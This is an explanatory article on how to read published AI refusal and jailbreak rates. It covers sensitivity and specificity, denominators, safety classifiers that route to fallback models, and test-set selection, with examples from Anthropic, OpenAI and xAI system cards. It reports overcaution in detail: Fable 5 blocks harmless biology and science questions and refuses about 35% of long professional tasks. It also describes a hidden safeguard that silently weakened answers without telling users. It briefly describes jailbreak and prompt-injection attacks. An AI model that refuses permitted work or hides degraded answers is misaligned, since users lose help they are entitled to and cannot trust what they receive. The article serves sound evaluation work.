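# Reporting AI refusal and jailbreak rates so that non-experts read them correctly

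## What refusal and jailbreak rates are

AI developers publish percentages that describe how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it gives harmful help. An over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests in a stated set that a model refuses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a language model the company released on September 1, 2026, reports an over-refusal rate of 0.34% on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site.

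Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on prompts that touch on sensitive subjects but that a model ought to answer, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model declined about 3 in every 1,000 of them. This figure describes only the test prompts, but readers can easily mistake it for the rate of needless refusals in everyday use of Claude, which could be lower or higher. It could be lower because most everyday requests are presumably nowhere near a sensitive subject. It could be higher because Anthropic ran the test without the extra safeguards it switches on for the public, and it acknowledges in the same document that those safeguards still block some harmless work.

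### The system card

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a developer's own account of a model's tests, safeguards and known problems, published with the model. In the introduction to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI calls the document "a detailed report of the work we did".

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house. Its policy experts wrote the specifications for simulated users and read the transcripts afterwards. Outside firms did some of the attacking. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get working software exploits out of the model. Anthropic uses outside testers as part of its compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act. The card runs to more than 200 pages, and the general refusal tables fill only a few of them.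 The rest covers weapons risk, cybersecurity, the model's honesty, its possible welfare, and its scores on coding and science tests.

Most readers who comment publicly on these cards are specialists. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the latest of many such reviews, goes through Anthropic's November card section by section. In June, Willison (2026), a software blogger, reported that another reader, Jonathon Ready, had noticed in the 319-page card for the earlier Fable 5 a safeguard that quietly limited the model's help with building frontier language models. Fortune (2026) covered the story, and Anthropic apologized, promised to make the safeguard visible, and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined its filters. Far more people probably learned of the safeguard from the news than from the card, and the same is likely true of refusal and jailbreak rates.

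### Two errors and four cells

A safeguard can fail by refusing a harmless request or by helping with a harmful one. Sorting requests by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them gives a table with four cells.

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Correct refusal (true positive) | Harmful help (false negative) |
| Harmless request | Over-refusal (false positive) | Correct answer (true negative) |

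Doctors use the same layout for diagnostic tests. A harmful request corresponds to the illness and a refusal to a positive result, so the medical terms apply almost unchanged.

| Term | For a medical test | For refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Of the people who are ill, the share who test positive | Of the harmful requests, the share that the model refuses |
| Specificity | Of the people who are well, the share who test negative | Of the harmless requests, the share that the model answers |
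| False positive | A well person who tests positive | A harmless request that the model refuses |
| False negative | An ill person who tests negative | A harmful request that the model helps with |
| Predictive value | Of the people who test positive, the share who are ill | Of the refused requests, the share that really were harmful |

The over-refusal rate is the false positive rate, or 100% minus the specificity. So Fable 5.1 had a specificity of 99.66% on Anthropic's harmless prompts on claude.ai. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests in a stated set that receive the harmful help requested. It is only roughly 100% minus the sensitivity, because a model can respond to a harmful request without giving harmful help. Anthropic therefore publishes a "harmless response rate", which counts safe redirections as well as flat refusals. On claude.ai it was 99.53%, and Anthropic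 graded the responses to the other 0.47% of harmful prompts as facilitating harm.

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes OpenAI's move away from training models either to comply or to refuse outright, and towards "safe completions", which give as much help as the safety policy allows. For example, a model may answer a question about a dangerous topic in general terms and leave out the operational detail. The safe completion rate is the share of responses that break no safety policy, whether or not they refuse. These partial answers don't fit neatly into a table with only two columns, for compliance and refusal, but a model can still make the two errors such a table shows, which are refusing harmless requests and helping with harmful ones.

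Unlike the first two terms, predictive value is the share of refusals that were right. Neither published rate alone is enough to calculate it, because it also depends on how common harmful requests are.

"Positive" means whatever the tester was looking for, so "false positive" can mean opposite errors in different reports. Anthropic uses the term for a harmless request that a safeguard blocked. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), a large test of over-refusal, used language models to screen its test prompts and labeled the safe ones positive. Its 16% false positive rate is therefore the share of toxic prompts that the screening let through as safe.

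Jailbreak rates belong in the top row of the four-cell table. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request to get past a model's safeguards, such as wrapping it in a role-play or a false claim of authority. The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals, or of attempts, for which a grader judged that the jailbreak worked. Developers often report the share that failed instead. For GPT-5, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful prompts and measured the share of responses that were not unsafe. On prompts about non-violent crime, this was 0.995 for the reasoning version of the model and 0.985 for its predecessor, o3, which means attacks succeeded 0.5% and 1.5% of the time. A refusal rate under attack measures something slightly different. OpenAI reports that its later model GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other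 8.5% are not all successful attacks, since a model can respond without giving the attacker anything useful.

### Why either rate alone can be perfect

A program that refuses everything never helps anyone do harm but has an over-refusal rate of 100%, while one that refuses nothing has a rate of zero. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a test of exaggerated caution, makes both points. In that test, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, run without a protective instruction, refused only four of 250 safe prompts, two of them partially, but it also complied with even the most unsafe prompts in the set. Anyone shown only the refusal count for safe prompts would have thought it excellent. The GPT-5 score has the opposite weakness, because a model that refused every prompt would earn a perfect 1 for producing nothing unsafe.

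Real models lie between these extremes, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Fable 5.1 shows a small version of this tradeoff. Anthropic tested it through the API, the interface that programmers use, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation). The model refused none of the harmless prompts and responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful ones. On claude.ai, where its system prompt included safety instructions, the harmless response rate rose to 99.53%, but the model also refused 0.34% of the harmless prompts. Most people would accept that tradeoff, but quoting the 0% over-refusal rate with the 99.53% harmless response rate would hide it and describe a configuration that nobody tested.

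Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how often a model rejected toxic prompts and how often it rejected safe ones that looked risky. This strong tendency also appears in newer models. On coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. But OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. A model may refuse more harmful requests because it recognizes them more accurately, or only because it is more cautious and refuses more requests of both kinds. To tell which is the case, readers need both rates, measured on the same configuration.

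### Where the over-refusal tests came from

Early safety tests measured almost entirely harmful output. One widely used set, from 2020, contained 100,000 sentence openings for testing how often a model would continue them with something toxic. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues built XSTest to measure the opposite failure, refusing safe requests. They wrote 250 safe prompts by hand, 25 in each of ten types, that resemble dangerous ones in their wording, such as a question about the best way to gut a fish. For contrast, they added 200 unsafe prompts, mostly by making small edits to the safe ones, changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person", for example. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. It treated a question about where to buy a can of coke as a request for drugs. Because writing prompts by hand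 doesn't scale, Cui and colleagues automated the process in 2024 for OR-Bench. They had one language model write toxic prompts and rewrite them into harmless ones that still sounded risky, then kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. OR-Bench contains 80,000 over-refusal prompts, a subset of about 1,000 especially hard ones, and 600 toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything.

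Both sets are now old. By 2024, Cui and colleagues already considered XSTest too simple for the newest models, because the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 handled nearly all of the 250 safe prompts properly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists the set as saturated, meaning roughly that scores are so close to the top that they no longer separate good models from better ones. XSTest is still used as a routine check. The lab's data cover 81 models and come from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard also run at Stanford.

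Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page uses a reduced version of the benchmark, with a sample of 300 prompts, half benign and half toxic, and answers from 26 models of the GPT-4o generation and earlier. A program looks for stock refusal phrases and gives a point for each benign prompt answered and each toxic prompt refused. Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter version has the lowest score, 0.50. A model that refused all 300 prompts, or none of them, would get the same score.

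Researchers still use phrase-matching to count refusals in models newer than those it was first used on. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used it in *No for Some, Yes for Others* to test 16 open models that had to label texts while playing a persona, such as a person of a given religion. When the models judged offensiveness, the refusal rate fell from 87% in one Llama 2 model to 0.1% in a Llama 3.2 model, but it rose between the first and second generations of Google's Gemma. Newer models do not always over-refuse less, so an older model's score is a poor guide to its successor's.

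Anthropic's 0.34% comes from its own prompts, not from either public set. The company updates the evaluation between releases, so even its figures for older models change from one card to the next.

### The model and the safety classifier

A refusal from Claude or ChatGPT may come from the model itself, which learned in training to decline certain requests. It may instead come from a safety classifier, a separate program that screens requests or answers and can block them or pass them to another model. OpenAI uses both and also checks conversations afterward.

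Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the second kind works. The classifiers are smaller AI systems that detect biology tasks on a protected list. When one flags a request, the request goes to a less capable model, Opus 5, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives and accepted them because it judged that a single misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from and retrained it, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Changes to classifiers can also increase false positives. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after an interruption, it said that a new classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

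Fable 5.2, the current version, keeps this arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page explains that in most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity queries go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries go to Opus 5. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to vetted users as Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz notes differs only in having looser safeguards. The same model can therefore have two quite different refusal rates at the same time, depending on the safeguards around it.

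Fable 5 is the clearest example of how far apart the figures can get. Tested through the API without its production safeguards, it refused 0.01% of Anthropic's harmless prompts. Anthropic said at launch that those safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, counting the times they were right to trigger. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks that a model carries out by itself, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. The system had flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and handed them to Opus 4.8 partway through. It recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so someone reading only the answers would not have known that a different model had written them.

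## What is counted, and out of how many

Fable 5's refusal figures differ so widely partly because testers counted different things. A rate is the number of cases counted, such as refusals (the numerator), divided by the total they come from, such as prompts or sessions (the denominator). Two testers can each publish a "refusal rate" while counting different cases out of different totals.

### What counts as a refusal

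Many responses that testers count as refusals are milder than a flat no. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 describes a test of political even-handedness that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts taking opposing sides of an issue. A Claude model graded the answers, and Fable 5 had a higher refusal rate than other recent models. When Anthropic reviewed the responses, it found that most were not flat refusals. For example, when a prompt asked for a one-sided persuasive essay, the model often wrote a brief outline followed by counterarguments. XSTest has a separate category for partial refusals, but Anthropic's single rate for the even-handedness test combines them with flat refusals. A safe completion, which helps only as far as the policy allows, could be counted as a refusal or not, depending on the grader's instructions.

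For Fable 5, a refusal could also be a fallback, in which Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps switched automatically and told the user. In the API, a classifier's flag blocked the request, and the developer's program received a reason for the refusal but no answer, unless the developer had set up a fallback. The same question could therefore get an answer in the app but not in the API, so a tester's refusal count would depend on which one they used.

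The hidden safeguard on building frontier language models neither refused requests nor switched them to another model. It used methods such as modifying the prompt and steering the model's internal activity, according to the card's original wording, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. No outside count of refusals could have included these cases, because the user received what looked like an ordinary reply. Within 48 hours, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to an Opus model. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it expected more false alarms, because a visible safeguard is easier to work around and so has to cover more requests. The measured refusal rate probably went up as a result, though most users would call the change an improvement.

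### Higher is better, lower is better

Some developers report how often a model responded well, and others report how often it responded badly. Anthropic does both on neighboring pages. Through the API, Fable 5 had a harmless response rate of 96.94%, where higher is better, and an over-refusal rate of 0.01%, where lower is better. Higher is also better for OpenAI's GPT-5 jailbreak score of 0.995, which is a rate of good outcomes.

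xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) counts the bad one. xAI sent Grok 4 thousands of clearly criminal requests in six languages and reported the share that the model answered. The table row is labeled "Refusals" and the figure in it is 0.00. Someone skimming the table could conclude that Grok 4 never refuses, when in fact it refused almost everything. The zero is also a rounded number. It covers any rate below 0.5%, which in a hypothetical set of 3,000 requests would allow up to 14 answers. On AgentHarm, a test in which the model has to carry out malicious tasks in several steps, the answer rate was 0.14, or 14%.

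Subtracting one company's figure from 1 makes both run in the same direction, but they still aren't comparable. xAI counted answers to requests that the model should have refused, while OpenAI counted responses that broke its safety policy. A cautious partial answer could therefore count against Grok 4 but in favor of GPT-5. The two companies also used different prompts.

Whether a report counts harmless or harmful responses also affects how large a difference looks. Fable 5's harmless response rate was 96.94% on the API and 98.51% on claude.ai, which sounds like a small gain. The same results give a harmful response rate of 3.06% on the API and about half that, 1.49%, on claude.ai.

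### Prompts, conversations and organizations

Most safety tests divide by the number of prompts or responses. These totals are equal if each prompt is run once, but testers often run a task several times and count the runs. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench, a coding test, hit a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. Jailbreak testers may count attempts or goals.

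A rate can change a great deal when it is counted over whole conversations instead of single messages. On single messages about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 gave a harmless response 99.34% of the time through the API. In Anthropic's simulated conversations on the same subject, the model behaved appropriately from start to finish in 58%, with a margin of error of 14 points. On claude.ai, with its system prompt, the two figures were 99.95% and 96%. A long conversation gives a model many chances to respond inappropriately, and doing so once is enough to fail, but length alone does not explain the gap. The simulated users also tried to steer the model towards harm, and "appropriate" is probably a stricter standard than "harmless".

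A safeguard can also affect a small share of all traffic but a large share of one organization's requests. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic estimated that its hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If 1,000 organizations each sent 1,000 requests, 0.03% of the traffic would be 300 requests and 0.1% of the organizations would be one, so the safeguard would quietly weaken 30% of that organization's requests. The real share would be lower if the affected organizations send more requests than average, as AI developers may well do.

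### From messages to sessions

The share of sessions that a safeguard interrupts is almost always larger than the share of messages it stops. If a hypothetical safeguard wrongly stops 0.2% of messages, or 1 in 500, the probability that every message in a 25-message session gets through is 0.998 to the power of 25, or about 0.951. The other 4.9% of sessions contain at least one wrongful stop. By the same calculation, a person who has 20 such sessions in a month, and so sends 500 messages, has a 63% chance of at least one interruption. The developer could truthfully publish the rate as 0.2% of messages, 4.9% of sessions or 63% of such users each month.

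This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that one wrongful stop doesn't make another more likely. If they cluster, the same number of errors affects fewer people, but each of them has more messages wrongly stopped. The table below shows 1,000 hypothetical users over a month. In the last column, all the errors fall on 20 of them, who lose one message in ten.

| Hypothetical month | Errors independent | Errors confined to 20 users |
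|---|---|---|
| Messages wrongly stopped | 1,000 of 500,000 (0.2%) | 1,000 of 500,000 (0.2%) |
| Sessions interrupted | 976 of 20,000 (4.9%) | 371 of 20,000 (1.9%) |
| Users interrupted at least once | 632 of 1,000 (63%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |

Real errors look much more like the last column. A classifier reacts to subject matter, and people tend to stay with their subject, both within a session and from one day to the next. A small independent test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how sharp the divisions were. The tester took 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects in a standard academic exam set and put them to Fable 5. The safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%:

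| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocks affected 36% of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them. All 15 biology questions were blocked, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics were. If blocks had fallen at random at a rate of 36%, the chance of none among those 45 would have been about two in a billion. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, but it is enough to show that the errors were not independent. The 36% depends on the tester's choice of subjects. It would have been 100% with only biology questions and zero with only mathematics questions.

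Errors may also build up within a session. 10a Labs, a firm that spent about 20 hours attacking the type of safeguards Fable 5 uses for Anthropic, found that the classifiers reacted to risky keywords and also to the overall pattern of a task once enough pieces had appeared together. So a message that would pass on its own might trigger a block late in a long job.

### Three figures for one model

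The launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 produced three figures that seem to contradict one another. Two are Anthropic's "less than 5% of sessions" and the 35% of tasks from Agents' Last Exam. The third comes from Vals AI, which tests models on professional and academic tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives no percentage but confirms a high refusal rate in the API, especially in those two fields. Agents' Last Exam, introduced in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), has more than 1,000 long tasks from 55 fields of professional work, developed with over 250 industry experts.

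| | Numerator | Denominator | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions with at least one fallback, justified or not | All sessions in early use | Under 5% |
| Vals AI | Questions refused in the API | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks in which the safeguards stepped in | Long professional tasks | About 35% |

All three can be true at once. A near-total block on biology questions was roughly what Anthropic intended at launch. Most sessions have nothing to do with biology or hacking. If 40 of every 1,000 sessions do, and the safeguards trigger in all 40 and in five others, the overall rate is 4.5%, even though people working in those two fields are interrupted every time. Agents' Last Exam falls in between because it contains far more science than everyday use does and each task is long enough to be flagged at many points.

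Other results fit this explanation. Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent tester, recorded fallbacks in about 8% of tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions, but in only 2% of tasks in a test of office work. The system card's own over-refusal rate on claude.ai, 0.49%, is lower than any of these. The prompts in that test cover 16 policy areas rather than just biology and hacking, and a harmless question that Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place would presumably not count as a refusal.

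For a biologist in June, the Vals AI figure was the better guide, and it meant expecting to work with Opus 4.8 in the app or to get no answer in the API. For someone with a mixture of ordinary questions, "under 5%" was a fair guide to how often a session would involve a switch. It didn't show how often a message would, because that depends on session length. If switches were independent, a rate of 5% of sessions would mean about 0.2% of messages in 25-message sessions but about 1% in five-message sessions. The figure is also an average across all users, so many would never have seen a switch.

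A company considering Fable 5 for long automated jobs would have learned most from Agents' Last Exam, if its work resembled the test. A law firm and a drug developer could expect very different rates. A block also has different consequences for such a buyer. The Decoder reports that rerouted requests still count toward the bill. In the small test of exam questions, the block produced an error message instead of a switch to another model. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* warns that one such error can halt the whole job when several AI agents work together.

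### How testers scored the fallback answers

Fable 5's safeguards send some questions to Opus 4.8, so a tester has to decide which model's score those answers count toward. Artificial Analysis counted them toward Fable 5's. On that basis, Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge. This was the highest result up to then, although the safeguards had sent 9% of the questions to Opus 4.8.

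Vals AI published Fable 5's scores on two bases. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The difference is about 75 questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's rank fell from second to 94th as a result. On Vals AI's overall index, the score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

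Agents' Last Exam reported separate pass rates for the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone (22.8%) and those that the safeguards had diverted (17.6%). The composite was 22.0%, against 24.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These numbers don't quite fit the 35%. If the safeguards had diverted 35% of the tasks, a plain average would be about 21.0%. A composite of 22.0% corresponds to a diverted share of about 15%. Either the evaluators weighted the tasks in some way or the 35% has a different denominator from the pass rates, so it would be unwise to combine the 35% with the pass rates.

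BridgeMind, a benchmark project, took the harshest approach when it retested Fable 5 after an interruption in service. Rentier Digital, a personal blog, reports that nine of the 12 debugging tasks went to Opus 4.8 partway through and that BridgeMind scored each of those nine as zero. The debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, mostly because of the rerouting rather than any loss of skill. Anthropic's card gives no Fable 5 result for ProgramBench, a test in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of work.

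A score that counts refusals as failures describes what a developer gets from the API without a fallback. The blended score is closer to what people get in the apps. To judge Fable 5's own ability, a reader needs the score on tasks it completed alone. That score can still mislead, because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.

### What later versions changed

Fable 5's launch figures soon went out of date, even though the model's name stayed the same. When it returned after the interruption, its added safeguards affected some kinds of programming much more than others. Mercor, a company that tests AI on professional work, ran the same tests before and after. The pass rate fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on diagnosing faults from a running system's records, but only from 61.33% to 59.33% on connecting software together. It barely changed on a separate test of office-type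 work, so someone who followed only that test would have missed the change.

Anthropic later loosened some of the safeguards. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that cybersecurity flags on Opus 5, a separate model, still lead to a fallback to Opus 4.8, but less often than on Fable 5. The larger change for Fable 5 came in August, when Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by 85%. That percentage is measured against the number of biology fallbacks before the update. If 40 sessions in 1,000 had one before, about six would have one afterwards. The figure does not mean that 85% of biology requests now get through, and it does not show which ones do. Anthropic expected most of the benefit to go to everyday health questions, education and clinical work. It still sent virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology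 research or drug development.

LatchBio, a bioinformatics company, tested the next version, Fable 5.1, and found that it refused all of the company's long biology tasks and nearly all of its tasks on biosecurity and therapeutics. So a drug researcher's refusal rate may hardly have changed, even though students with biology homework were probably no longer getting most of their earlier interruptions by then.

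## Why test rates differ from rates in ordinary use

Most published refusal rates come from a fixed set of test prompts, and testers usually pick prompts they expect to cause trouble. A model that answers nearly everything in daily use can therefore score badly, and a good score on one set may not carry over to another.

### Choosing prompts for difficulty

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) reports Astra's safe completion rate on Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations that represent difficult examples from production traffic (the requests that real users send). OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that error rates on the set "are not representative of average production traffic". It gives a similar warning about its tests of how Astra treats users under 18, which use some of the hardest examples from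 production.

The name "Production Benchmark" makes it easy to forget that OpenAI selected difficult conversations for the test. The conversations reflect real use, but the share of unsafe responses among them doesn't measure the share in ordinary use, just as the breakdown rate among cars in a repair shop doesn't measure the rate among all cars. A reader could reasonably misread a hypothetical score of 90% as meaning that one in ten responses to real users is unsafe.

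OpenAI also ran these tests without its system-level safeguards. The scores therefore include harmful answers that a safety classifier would have stopped, and don't reflect any times it would have blocked a harmless answer by mistake.

### Sets built from an older model's failures

Choosing prompts from past failures also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose an older and a newer model each mishandle 100 of the same 1,000 difficult conversations, with 50 failures in common. Both models have the same failure rate on these conversations. But if a tester builds a set from the older model's 100 failures, the older model fails on all of them and the newer one on only 50. In practice, answers vary from run to run, so the older model would pass some on a second try, but the set would still favor the newer model.

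OpenAI acknowledges this effect in a test of known jailbreaks. Attacker models wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so OpenAI says the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol were to be expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model not used in Astra's training, which helps show that Astra had not simply learned one attacker's style. The older models were still at a disadvantage, however, because all the prompts were written to get past them.

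Anthropic had the same problem when measuring prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, drew 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Models that the contestants had targeted usually do worse on such attacks, so Anthropic left those models out of the comparison in its card for Fable 5.1.

OpenAI reports that Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety evaluations. Some of Astra's gain on the Production Benchmarks may come from how OpenAI chose the conversations, depending on which models' failures it included. A fairer comparison would use conversations chosen without looking at how either model had handled them.

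### How Anthropic chooses its prompts

Anthropic builds its standard test sets by subject. Its single-turn tests use prompts that are each a single request with no earlier conversation. One set contains requests that are harmful or clearly violate its usage policy, and the other contains the harmless but sensitive requests behind the 0.34% figure. Both sets cover the same policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Anthropic tests ambiguous requests and longer conversations separately.

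The Fable 5.1 card gives these results:

| Model | Harmless response rate, API | Harmless response rate, claude.ai | Over-refusal rate, API | Over-refusal rate, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The over-refusal rates are low partly because Anthropic keeps ambiguous requests out of this set. Including them would probably raise the rates even if the models stayed the same. In its card for a later model, Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests". That describes results on test prompts like these, but a journalist could easily quote it as a claim about everyday use.

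The overall refusal rate also depends on the mix of subjects in the test set. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 on claude.ai refused 1.35% of the harmless prompts about child safety, 0.45% of those about suicide and self-harm, and 0.31% of those about disordered eating. A set with more child-safety prompts would therefore give the same model a higher overall rate. The mix of languages could have a similar effect, and real users' prompts are unlikely to match the test set's mix of subjects or languages.

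On harmful prompts, most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from those about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades this test strictly and counted many such responses as harmful even though they discouraged drug use. So the 5.33% of responses that failed the test did not all simply help someone do harm.

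A small test set can also make one awkward prompt look like a general tendency. Anthropic tested its coding tool, Claude Code, with 61 prompts about permitted but sensitive security work, running each one ten times. The model helped in 98.4% of the 610 runs. The ten failures could all have come from a single prompt.

These tests all leave out the production classifiers, so their results can miss large changes in everyday use. For example, the August update to Fable 5's biology classifier (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*) would not have changed the model's over-refusal rate on such a test.

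### Why scores from different cards rarely compare

OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks because its earlier "Standard" evaluations were nearly saturated, and it dropped two prompt-injection tests for the same reason. Replacing a saturated set with a harder one is sensible, but it lowers scores even if the models are no worse. OpenAI says its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with those in the Astra card. An older model's score can also change because OpenAI has tested a later version of it.

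A trend across model cards can be misleading when the test changes between them. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a review of that model's card, called Anthropic's harmful-request test saturated when Opus 4.5 reached a harmless response rate of 99.78%. According to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic later added a category for illegal and controlled substances, separated suicide and self-harm from disordered eating, and merged two child-safety categories. Mythos Preview scored 97.84% on the revised test.

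Fable 5.1 then scored 94.67% on the API. Across the three scores, the share of harmful responses rose from 0.22% to 2.16% and then to 5.33%, a 24-fold increase. Some of that increase is probably real, because Fable 5.1 also did worse than Anthropic's other recent models on the same prompts. But the prompts changed between cards, and the drug category, which accounts for most of Fable 5.1's gap with Opus 5, was added late.

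Anthropic's updates to its tests can also change a single model's figures by a surprising amount. Fable 5's harmless response rate on claude.ai was originally 98.51%, but is listed as 99.54% in the Fable 5.1 card. This means the share of harmful responses fell by about two-thirds, from 1.49% to 0.46%. Its over-refusal rate there rose from 0.49% to 0.59%. Both of its API figures stayed the same, which suggests that something specific to claude.ai had changed, perhaps the system prompt.

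It is safest to compare models in the same table of the same model card, as long as the tester did not build the test set from one model's failures.

### One model, four over-refusal rates

The effect of the test set is clearest when researchers run the same models on several sets. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on four public sets of prompts. These were XSTest, OR-Bench, ToxiGen (hateful and harmless statements about minority groups) and BOLD (harmless sentence openings based on Wikipedia). Two language models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, graded every response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance.

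The table shows over-refusal rates for five of the models. The second XSTest column corrects what looks like an error in the first.

| Model | BOLD | XSTest, as published | XSTest, out of 250 | OR-Bench | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 0.62% | 1.56% | 2.8% | 40.70% | 50.04% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.80% | 4.22% | 7.6% | 11.12% | 17.08% |
| Teuken 7B | 1.91% | 11.11% | 20.0% | 4.62% | 32.28% |
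| Llama 2 7B | 8.87% | 9.78% | 17.6% | 10.38% | 6.62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.03% | 0.44% | 0.8% | 0.80% | 3.32% |

Airavata, a model from India, refused fewer than one in 100 harmless prompts in BOLD but half of those in ToxiGen. Teuken, a European model, refused less than half as often as Llama 3 on OR-Bench but more than twice as often on XSTest. A buyer who wanted the less restrictive of the two would choose Teuken based on OR-Bench and Llama 3 based on XSTest.

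Al Hasan and Biswas appear to have used the wrong denominator for their XSTest over-refusal rates. They define over-refusal as the share of benign prompts refused, and 250 of XSTest's 450 prompts are safe, so the denominator should be 250. But every XSTest rate in their table matches a whole number of prompts out of 450. Llama 3's 4.22%, for example, is 19 out of 450, while 19 out of 250 would be 7.6%. The table's margins of error, however, fit a total of 250.

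The correction reverses the overall comparison between the two sets. The full table has 22 models, one more than the text mentions. As published, the over-refusal rate is higher on OR-Bench for 14 models and on XSTest for eight. With 250 as the denominator, it is higher on XSTest for 14 and on OR-Bench for seven, with one tie.

Al Hasan and Biswas also found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance on OR-Bench. They conclude that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about how easily it gives harmful help. Cui and colleagues found a strong tradeoff on the same benchmark, which seems to conflict with this result, but they compared refusals of harmless prompts with refusals of toxic prompts, rather than with unsafe answers.

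The near-zero correlation also depends heavily on Airavata, which refused 40.70% of harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of toxic ones. Without Airavata, the correlation is about −0.40, so the other models that refused more harmless prompts tended to give fewer unsafe answers. Twenty models are too few to be sure of this, but the audit is only weak evidence against a tradeoff.

The two graders agreed closely on over-refusal. Their rates had a correlation of 0.99, and for Llama 3.1 8B on ToxiGen they gave rates of 8.61% and 8.71%. On harmful compliance the correlation was only 0.36, and one grader gave the same model a rate of 0.11% while the other gave it 1.12%.

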